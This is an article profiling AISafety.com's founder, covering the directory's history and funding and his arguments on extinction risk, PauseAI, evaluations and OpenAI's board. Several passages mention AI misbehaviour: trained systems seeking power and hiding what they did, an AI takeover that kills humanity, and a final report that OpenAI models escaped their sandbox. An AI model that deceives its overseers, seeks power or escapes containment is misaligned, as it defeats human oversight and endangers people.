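The third obstacle mattered most. Even with a loyal customer and no competition from Microsoft, he would have had only an office automation business, which was never his goal. If the data had been promising, he could have looked for another customer or continued the work as a research project.

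Elverlin had a "strong deontological aversion" to increasing AI capabilities, meaning that he thought it was wrong in itself. From the beginning, he therefore kept the startup as quiet as he could without provoking the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. The secrecy made it much harder to raise money and find customers, which probably helps explain why the startup depended on one client. In hindsight it protected little, because the client had started its own version and Microsoft was about to sell something similar to everyone. That was less obvious in 2021, a year before ChatGPT showed the public what language models could do.

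One commenter suggested that Elverlin could have begun with a "Wizard of Oz" product, in which the founders do the work by hand while the customer sees what looks like finished software. Elverlin thought this might have been feasible, although speed was a large part of what he was offering. The customer would probably have accepted slower service for the first couple of months, and the startup might have failed sooner, which he considered "highly desirable". A manual version would have been a good test of whether the company would buy, but would have shown nothing about GPT-3.

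Another reader thought a successful startup needed to think big and raise a lot of money, which would have been hard to do in secret. A third asked whether the project resembled ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous abilities. Elverlin said his team had been excited to learn of it, and that some kind of evaluation had been one of their possible routes to impact. Business data was much messier than ARC's carefully constructed tests, which he saw as both an advantage and a disadvantage. ARC Evals also had far more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $3,247,000 for it in the first half of 2023, about 30 times Elverlin's investment and his grant combined.

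He felt that he had learned a great deal, and expected the company, AISafety.com A/S, to change direction and perhaps contribute in another way.

### Two maps and a launch

Elverlin had owned the AISafety.com domain since 2017 and had already used it to publish a map of the AI safety community. He modelled it on Scott Alexander's map of the rationalist community and drew it with the program Fractal Mapper. Each city represented an organisation or person, and its size showed how much he thought they contributed to AI safety. He drew the borders according to his judgement of who worked on what. He promised to incorporate corrections, and in version 1.1 he moved OpenAI and DeepMind, added a trilogy of novels about AI and fixed the spelling of the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's name. One LessWrong reader downvoted the post because the forum's guidelines discouraged discussion of the community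 itself.

The map now on the site grew out of one that other people made in 2023. A pseudonymous organiser called plex got the project started, and an organisation called Nonlinear paid for it through a bounty. Its entries came from a spreadsheet that readers could comment on. *Map of AI Safety v2*, which announced the new version in April 2025, names the 2023 map as the original. The new map sorts organisations and projects into 16 categories, including governance, forecasting and capabilities research, and has a "graveyard" for those that have ended.

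The directory opened a year after the startup's closure was announced. *AISafety.com* (Elverlin, 2024), posted on LessWrong on 17 May 2024, presented it as a "list-of-lists" for people who wanted to help with AI safety but had trouble finding the right resources. The post credits Elverlin as project owner and funder, Melissa Samworth as designer, Bryce Robertson for resources and quality checks, a developer called nemo for the back end, and 18 volunteers.

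Much of the site's content already existed. The job listings came from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and the reading guide from AISafety.info, a site that answers questions about AI risk. The team adapted the lists of communities, events, projects and funders from work by Alignment Ecosystem Development, whose Discord server the reading group uses. This may explain why plex also counts AISafety.com among the results of several years of self-funded work. Elverlin supplied the domain and paid for the site, but the material came largely from projects connected to plex.

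### What it lists and how it stays current

By April 2026 the site had 11 resource pages. Such lists go out of date quickly, and for a while the team corrected them only when it learned of changes. Robertson then published a schedule of minimum checks, listed in the table with the pages.

| Page | What it offers | Scheduled checks |
|---|---|---|
| Courses | Self-study courses | Every 3 months |
| Communities | Online groups and more than 100 local ones | Every 3 months |
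| Events and training | Upcoming events and programmes, with a weekly newsletter | New entries twice a week; dates and deadlines every 2 weeks |
| Funders | Sources of money for safety projects, with a newsletter | Whether applications are open, every 2 weeks; full check every 3 months |
| Field map | Main organisations, programmes and projects | Links every month; full check every 3 months |
| Advisers | People who offer guidance calls | Every 3 months |
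| Volunteer projects | Projects looking for help | Every 3 months; request for updates from active projects every 6 months |
| Jobs | A selection from 80,000 Hours | Automatic |
| Donation guide | Advice on giving to the field | Links every 3 months; full review every 6 months |
| Media channels | Newsletters, podcasts and similar sources | Not in the schedule |
| Founder toolkit | Help with starting an organisation | Not in the schedule |

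A reader pointed out that hardly anyone would notice this work, because the "last updated" dates were hard to find. The team moved them to just below each page's title. Another reader wanted the funders page to show what share of applications each funder had approved in the past year, because people with financial responsibilities were afraid to change careers without knowing their chances. The team wondered whether low approval rates would put people off. The reader answered that he had met many people who worried about funding and none who were overconfident about it.

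Some pages also offer more judgement than others. A preview copy of the blog listings, *Media channels*, has a note that a blog by Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, last covered AI in 2023, which is more useful to a newcomer than a bare link.

In autumn 2025 the team redesigned the home page. According to *New homepage for AI safety resources*, the old version "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user". User research had found that many regular visitors knew of only one or two of the ten pages the site then had, and often found the others useful once shown them. The new design put the pages in a menu at the top, which a reader had asked for at the launch. *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, a preview of the new home page, describes the lists as focused on "preventing human extinction from AI", a narrower scope than the site's name suggests.

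The founder toolkit was released in April 2026. In *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026) argued that a shortage of organisations was holding the field back. The page grew largely out of a suggestion from Ryan Kidd, who kept sending the same links to people thinking of founding an organisation. Some funders also see a shortage. The announcement *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the Long-Term Future Fund is closing. It also predicts a large inflow of donations and too few organisations to use them.

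The toolkit covers incubators, investors, practical guides and fiscal sponsors, which are established charities that handle money and paperwork for new projects. A preview version, *Founder Toolkit*, lists the Anthology Fund, a $100 million fund for AI startups from the investment firm Menlo Ventures and Anthropic. The fund invests in companies working on "trust and safety tooling", among others. Its inclusion on a site Elverlin leads is surprising, because he once kept his own startup quiet for fear of advancing capabilities. The entry describes what the fund backs, so a founder who shares his worry can avoid it.

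That summer the team split events and training programmes into separate pages. *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs* explains that the listings had started to show how hard each programme is to get into and what it costs or pays. The team also added a list of programmes that run regularly, so people can plan before the next round opens.

### Who does the work, and who pays

Elverlin is project lead and works on the back end. Robertson manages the project and also leads Alignment Ecosystem Development. He closed his video agency after GPT-4 came out to work on AI safety full time. Samworth handles product design and the front end, and plex is listed as founder and adviser. These roles come from a preview version of *About us* that still has placeholder Latin in plex's biography, so they may have changed. The page lists 1.25 salaried positions, one full-time and one part-time,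 and more than 30 volunteers, who mostly join for particular projects.

Once a year the core team and a group of volunteers spend a long weekend improving the site. *AISafety.com hackathon 2026* invited developers, designers, project managers and people with an audience to Blackpool, England, from 17 to 20 September. The venue was the EA Hotel, which houses people working on similar projects. Participants would get free meals and accommodation, and were to form small teams on the first day and choose their own projects.

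At launch, the directory had a "shoestring budget" and relied on volunteers and Elverlin's own money. The launch post stated that the project did not accept donations. Alignment Ecosystem Development's undated *AISafety.com Fundraiser* page asks the public to help pay for designers and developers and shows $0 raised.

The money now comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, at about $100,000 a year according to *About us*. The fund's own list of grants broadly matches this. In 2025 the fund recommended $91,000 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, financed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2026 it recommended $150,000 under the name AISafety.com, with $29,000 from Tallinn and $121,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The list has no grant under either name from 2021 to 2024, which fits with Elverlin paying the bills at the launch. Some of the money may support other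 work, because Alignment Ecosystem Development also runs an online course and a list of reserved web domains.

It is unclear whether the directory is a continuation of Elverlin's company. *About us* describes the directory as a small nonprofit, and a separate charity, Ashgro, receives its grants. The directory may therefore be a new project under the startup's name.

### Evidence of use

The team's announcements include no visitor numbers or counts of people who found a course, job or grant through the site. The best evidence of use comes from Chris Lons of AI Safety Quest, which offers guidance calls to people who want to enter the field. He wrote that its advisers, called Navigators, shared AISafety.com more than any other resource, and that a guided tour of the site could fill about a third of their calls. This fits a prediction made at the launch by an early reader, who thought they were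 unlikely to use the site because they already knew most of the resources, but put the chance of sending it to someone else within a year at 90 per cent.

There is less evidence that the site has had an effect. One commenter on the new map wasn't sure the map was useful but said the donation guide had led him to make a small donation to AI safety. He also said he had missed the guide's donation link at first, and the team agreed that its links had become less obvious. The site's value as a directory depends on how many newcomers would have found the same courses and groups without it, and nobody has measured this.

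## His views on extinction risk, delay and the AI companies

Elverlin has given most of his opinions on AI risk in short, blunt comments on the EA Forum that seldom include a full argument. He stated the core of his position there: "We should slow AI down", and "Otherwise I expect AI will kill us".

### Extinction or a very good future

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, an end-of-year post on the forum, asked readers to choose the mildest of 11 outcomes that they would still call doom. The first was a future of mass suffering, and the second was extinction. In the last two, people keep control of their future. In one of the seven in between, an AI keeps about a thousand people on a space station forever. In another, it freezes humanity, overheats the Earth while expanding into space, and thaws people out once the planet has recovered. In a third, it takes over without bloodshed and makes people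 much better off, but stops them from settling space.

Elverlin thought the question was confused. He expected either extinction or a very good future, with almost nothing in between. He wrote that the in-between outcomes were "not in a stable equilibrium", because people who are "powerless, worthless and an obstacle to those in power" end up dead.

He argues that after a takeover people could not defend themselves, would have nothing the AI needed, and would be using land and energy that it wanted. The argument also depends on a premise he left out, that the AI would not care about people at all. It does not apply to one of the seven outcomes, in which an AI causes a catastrophe that kills perhaps a tenth of humanity but does not take control, so the survivors are not powerless.

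Whether the other six are unstable depends on how the danger changes over time. If the AI has the same chance *q* of killing everyone each year, the chance that people last *t* years is (1 − *q*)^*t*. If *q* is 1 per cent, they have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium. At any constant risk, the AI eventually kills everyone, which supports Elverlin. But an AI that was secure in power and had fixed goals would have no more reason to kill people in year 500 than in year one. The risk could fall fast enough for people to survive indefinitely if the AI had spared them because it wanted to, but Elverlin would be right if it had spared them only because it still needed them.

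Someone, probably the poll's author, replied to Elverlin with two reasons why an AI might want to spare people. Keeping them alive would take few resources and would signal to any other superintelligence that the AI was willing to cooperate. Also, Christiano expects AI to have a tiny amount of something like kindness, enough for most people to survive a takeover. The person replying conceded that humans wiped out their closest competitors, but added that they protect many other species that are slightly in their way.

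Another comment in the thread estimated that sparing the Earth from overheating might delay an AI's expansion into space by about a month, losing it roughly one part in a trillion of everything it could gain. An AI that cared about people even slightly more than that would let them live, while one that didn't care at all would kill them for that small gain. The disagreement is therefore about whether training leaves an AI with any concern for people. The comparison with wildlife doesn't settle this, because an AI may lack the emotions that lead people to protect animals.

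Other participants gave the middle outcomes much more weight than Elverlin did. Among the 12 who answered, the median estimate of the chance of mass deaths was 15 per cent. The median for a takeover without mass deaths was also 15 per cent, though at most seven people answered that question.

### Deaths in expectation

The poll's author also asked at what probability of doom developing AGI becomes unacceptable. The median answer was 1 per cent, from at most seven people. Elverlin objected to the question, which he considered morally equivalent to asking what share of the world's population someone is willing to kill in expectation.

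A 1 per cent risk of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Elverlin called answers equivalent to a million and to a billion expected deaths "monstrous". He wrote that nobody is allowed to do something worse than the Holocaust in expectation, however much they want space travel, immortality or an end to factory farming. If the comparison is with the six million Jews whom the Nazis murdered, the highest risk he could accept is about 0.075 per cent.

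The reply was that AGI might also save lives. It could lift people out of poverty or prevent an engineered pandemic, and billions of people will die over the coming decades without it. About 60 million people die each year, so 80 million expected deaths equal about 16 months of ordinary deaths. An AGI that prevented a tenth of ordinary deaths would make up for them in under 14 years, so on a simple count of lives, a 1 per cent risk could be worth taking. But if Elverlin expects AI to kill everyone, he presumably puts the risk above 50 per cent, which means over four billion expected deaths, or about 67 years of ordinary deaths.

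Besides counting expected deaths, Elverlin denied that anyone may "unilaterally" gamble with everyone's life. In reply, he was asked whether it would then be acceptable for the United Nations to vote for AGI at a 33 per cent chance of doom, a level of risk that one paper had reportedly justified by economic growth. The question is hard for him because a vote would supply some consent but leave the expected deaths at more than 2.6 billion. He would have to accept either that consent matters apart from expected deaths or that the word "unilaterally" adds nothing to his objection.

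His equation also leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen his case. A world that lost 80 million people could recover, but extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. Anyone who gives those generations weight should find a 1 per cent risk of extinction worse than 80 million certain deaths.

These views lead Elverlin to judge the AI companies harshly. He once praised cultural works for making it common knowledge that the labs are "behaving strongly unethically". He also described meeting an Anthropic developer at a party during an effective altruism conference. The developer worked on capabilities, put the chance of doom at 50 per cent, and did not seem to have thought much about safety. Elverlin called this "a single data point".

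### Five more years

The campaign group PauseAI lobbies and protests for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Elverlin defended it several times in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a November 2024 discussion on the EA Forum. One critic there expected AI to do far more good than harm, and compared delaying it to delaying a cure for cancer. The critic would reject a five-year delay that cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider supporting PauseAI if the cut were something like 10 points, which seemed implausible to the critic. Elverlin replied that he did believe in a figure of about 10 points, but that the thread was probably not the best place to argue about it.

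Cutting extinction risk by 10 percentage points would prevent 800 million expected deaths, and cutting it by 0.001 points would prevent 80,000. Five years of delay could lead to at most about 300 million deaths, and only if AGI would have ended all death on the day it arrived. The delay therefore saves lives on balance if it cuts the risk by more than 3.75 points. Counting future generations would lower that threshold a great deal. Bostrom has calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts them fully, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The critic thought it unreasonable to take such figures literally, because people can predict so little about the distant future.

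Elverlin did not show how he arrived at his 10 points, and how plausible they are depends on the starting risk. Five years would have to remove two-thirds of the danger for someone who puts the risk at 15 per cent, but less than a fifth for someone who puts it above 50 per cent, as Elverlin seems to. The latter is a modest claim about what researchers and governments could do in five years, though it still assumes that they would use the time well and that nobody would secretly carry on.

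Elverlin was surprised when someone proposed, as an illustration, that waiting 70 years would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent. He suspected that this view was extremely rare and asked for a link to anyone who held it. The example implies an average reduction of 0.07 percentage points a year, whereas he estimated two points a year.

### PauseAI and the money for advocacy

Elverlin thought much of the criticism of PauseAI belonged in a different discussion, because it came from people who did not share the group's assumptions about AI. He wrote that someone who thinks shrimp cannot suffer has a strong argument against the Shrimp Welfare Project, but that this argument is separate from whether the project is well run. He agreed that lobbying is hard, that nobody knows what an extra dollar achieves, and that the other side probably has far more money. But he thought that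 "limited tractability is easily outweighed by a very high potential impact".

If 800 million lives are at stake, a campaign with one chance in 10,000 of winning the five-year delay would save 80,000 lives in expectation, and a small charity could rarely do better. This holds only if the campaign can't do harm. Several critics thought PauseAI could, by making people who worry about AI look foolish or by allying with groups whose policies have little to do with extinction. One compared its members to amateurs who join a professional football match and have to be kept from hurting their own side. An equal chance of equally large harm would cancel the expected benefit. Elverlin conceded that a second organisation, run by highly competent and well-connected people, would be welcome and might be more effective.

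The evidence of harm in the thread was weak. Marcus Abramovitch had written that PauseAI's protesters called Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, evil. On 25 November Elverlin pointed out that the video Abramovitch supplied did not show this. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* Abramovitch accepted the correction and said the protesters had chanted that OpenAI "sucks" and that Amodei was "reckless". He still considered himself "directionally correct". Another critic thought protests were as premature as an Extinction Rebellion blockade would have been in the mid-nineteenth century. That argument looks weaker now that a US senator, Bernie Sanders, has announced a bill to ban superintelligence, although nothing shows that PauseAI deserves credit for the bill.

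Money for this kind of advocacy is hard to find. According to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, one foundation, Good Ventures, supplied more than half of the field's philanthropic funding but had stopped supporting MIRI and Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lukeprog (2025) instead attributed gaps in the field to funders receiving no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. That may explain many gaps, but it cannot explain why an established group such as MIRI lost its grants.

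Elverlin's position is close to MIRI's. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and wrote that nothing less would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. Elverlin also expects extinction and believes AI development must slow down. But he is more willing than MIRI to see value in a partial measure such as a five-year delay, even though he estimates that it would leave most of the danger in place. He may also be more certain than MIRI's leaders that nobody would survive a takeover. Someone who replied to him in the poll thread attributed to Yudkowsky and Soares the view that an AI might well preserve some people as part of a bargain with other superintelligences, but could not find the passage.

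### Evaluations and "safety-washing"

Evaluations are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for better ones. Its *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* gave three reasons: many proposals for governing AI depend on knowing what models can do, disagreements about risk are often disagreements about capabilities, and people need to know how capable the most advanced models are.

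Elverlin rejected all three. He wrote that evaluations are an input to *ineffective* governance, and called the companies' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and "roadmaps towards an unsurvivable future". He called the disagreements about risk "performative" and asked for a recent, substantial published example. He also said that nobody could draw a conclusion that matters for a decision from tests like Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, or RE-Bench, which measures skill at AI research and engineering. His own startup had once considered contributing through evaluation.

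A member of the funder's staff replied that companies were not the main audience for the results, and that voluntary frameworks should not, in the long term, decide what gets released. Elverlin and the staff member were closer on that point than Elverlin's tone suggested. The staff member also gave two published examples of disagreement and said that many sceptics sincerely hold their views. The staff member described the tests as imperfect but useful proxies for dangerous abilities, and said they would have to become harder before anyone could rely on them. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* acknowledged that Cybench measures only a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability and does not test whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown vulnerabilities.

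Events in 2026 showed that Elverlin had gone too far. That April, Anthropic cited a leap in hacking ability when it restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. Anthropic could only have learned about this leap by testing the model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports that Mythos solved 83.1 per cent of CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks built from flaws in real software. The best systems had solved about 20 per cent when the benchmark came out in June 2025.

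The restriction did not last long. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Testing had changed who could use the technology and when but had not stopped Anthropic from building it, and Elverlin thinks that building it will kill people.

An adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, makes a fuller version of Elverlin's case in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*. The adviser argues that tests by outside organisations can prevent a disaster only if some rule forbids companies to build or release dangerous models, and knew of no model that such a test had ever blocked or delayed. Anthropic restricted Mythos voluntarily, so it is not a counterexample. The adviser also argues that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since they let companies continue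 until someone shows that a model is dangerous. Evaluators also depend on the companies for access, which makes it risky for them to criticise the companies.

A defender of evaluators answered that rules do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators had often helped to get them passed. The defender compared AI with medicines, which American drug makers have had to prove safe and effective only since 1962, after a public outcry and decades of weaker rules that helped prepare for the stricter one. This is a good reason to have evaluators ready before a law requires them, but it will not reassure someone who expects the first AI disaster to cause human extinction.

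### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Christiano, who had argued with Elverlin about the meaning of "alignment" three years earlier, was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also sit on the company's board, but according to the foundation he is only a non-voting observer there. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI.

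In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He thought AI could fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and six months later might have made more progress in algorithms than people had made in nearly a decade. He said developers were training their systems to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the systems to seek power and hide what they had done. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He was joining the board because he thought the company could reduce the risk considerably "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and he asked the world to judge it by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

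A commenter, apparently Elverlin, asked whether Christiano had reason to believe that the committee and the board would "in practice be a meaningful check on OpenAI". The closest thing to an answer in Christiano's statement is that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members and the company's leaders took the issues. That is some evidence of good intentions, but a meaningful check would have to restrain OpenAI even if those intentions failed.

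The nonprofit has considerable formal power, since it appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Another reader quoted OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, which lets the committee require safety measures, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a summary of an interview with Tyler Whitmer about the nonprofit, concludes that the committee has "real teeth" but may lack the will to use them. The overlap between the two boards gives some grounds for that doubt. When Christiano joined, nine people sat on both, including Altman, the chief executive whom the nonprofit is supposed to restrain.

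Other readers wondered whether Christiano would speak out if the committee failed. He confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, and that he had never mentioned it publicly. He also said he owned no OpenAI shares. One reader who had raised the concern found his long explanation reasonable.

The committee's authority may also take effect too late. The agreement expressly mentions halting releases, but a commenter pointed out that most of the extinction risk comes from training a model and running it inside the company. OpenAI's models had escaped from their sandbox that July, before any release.
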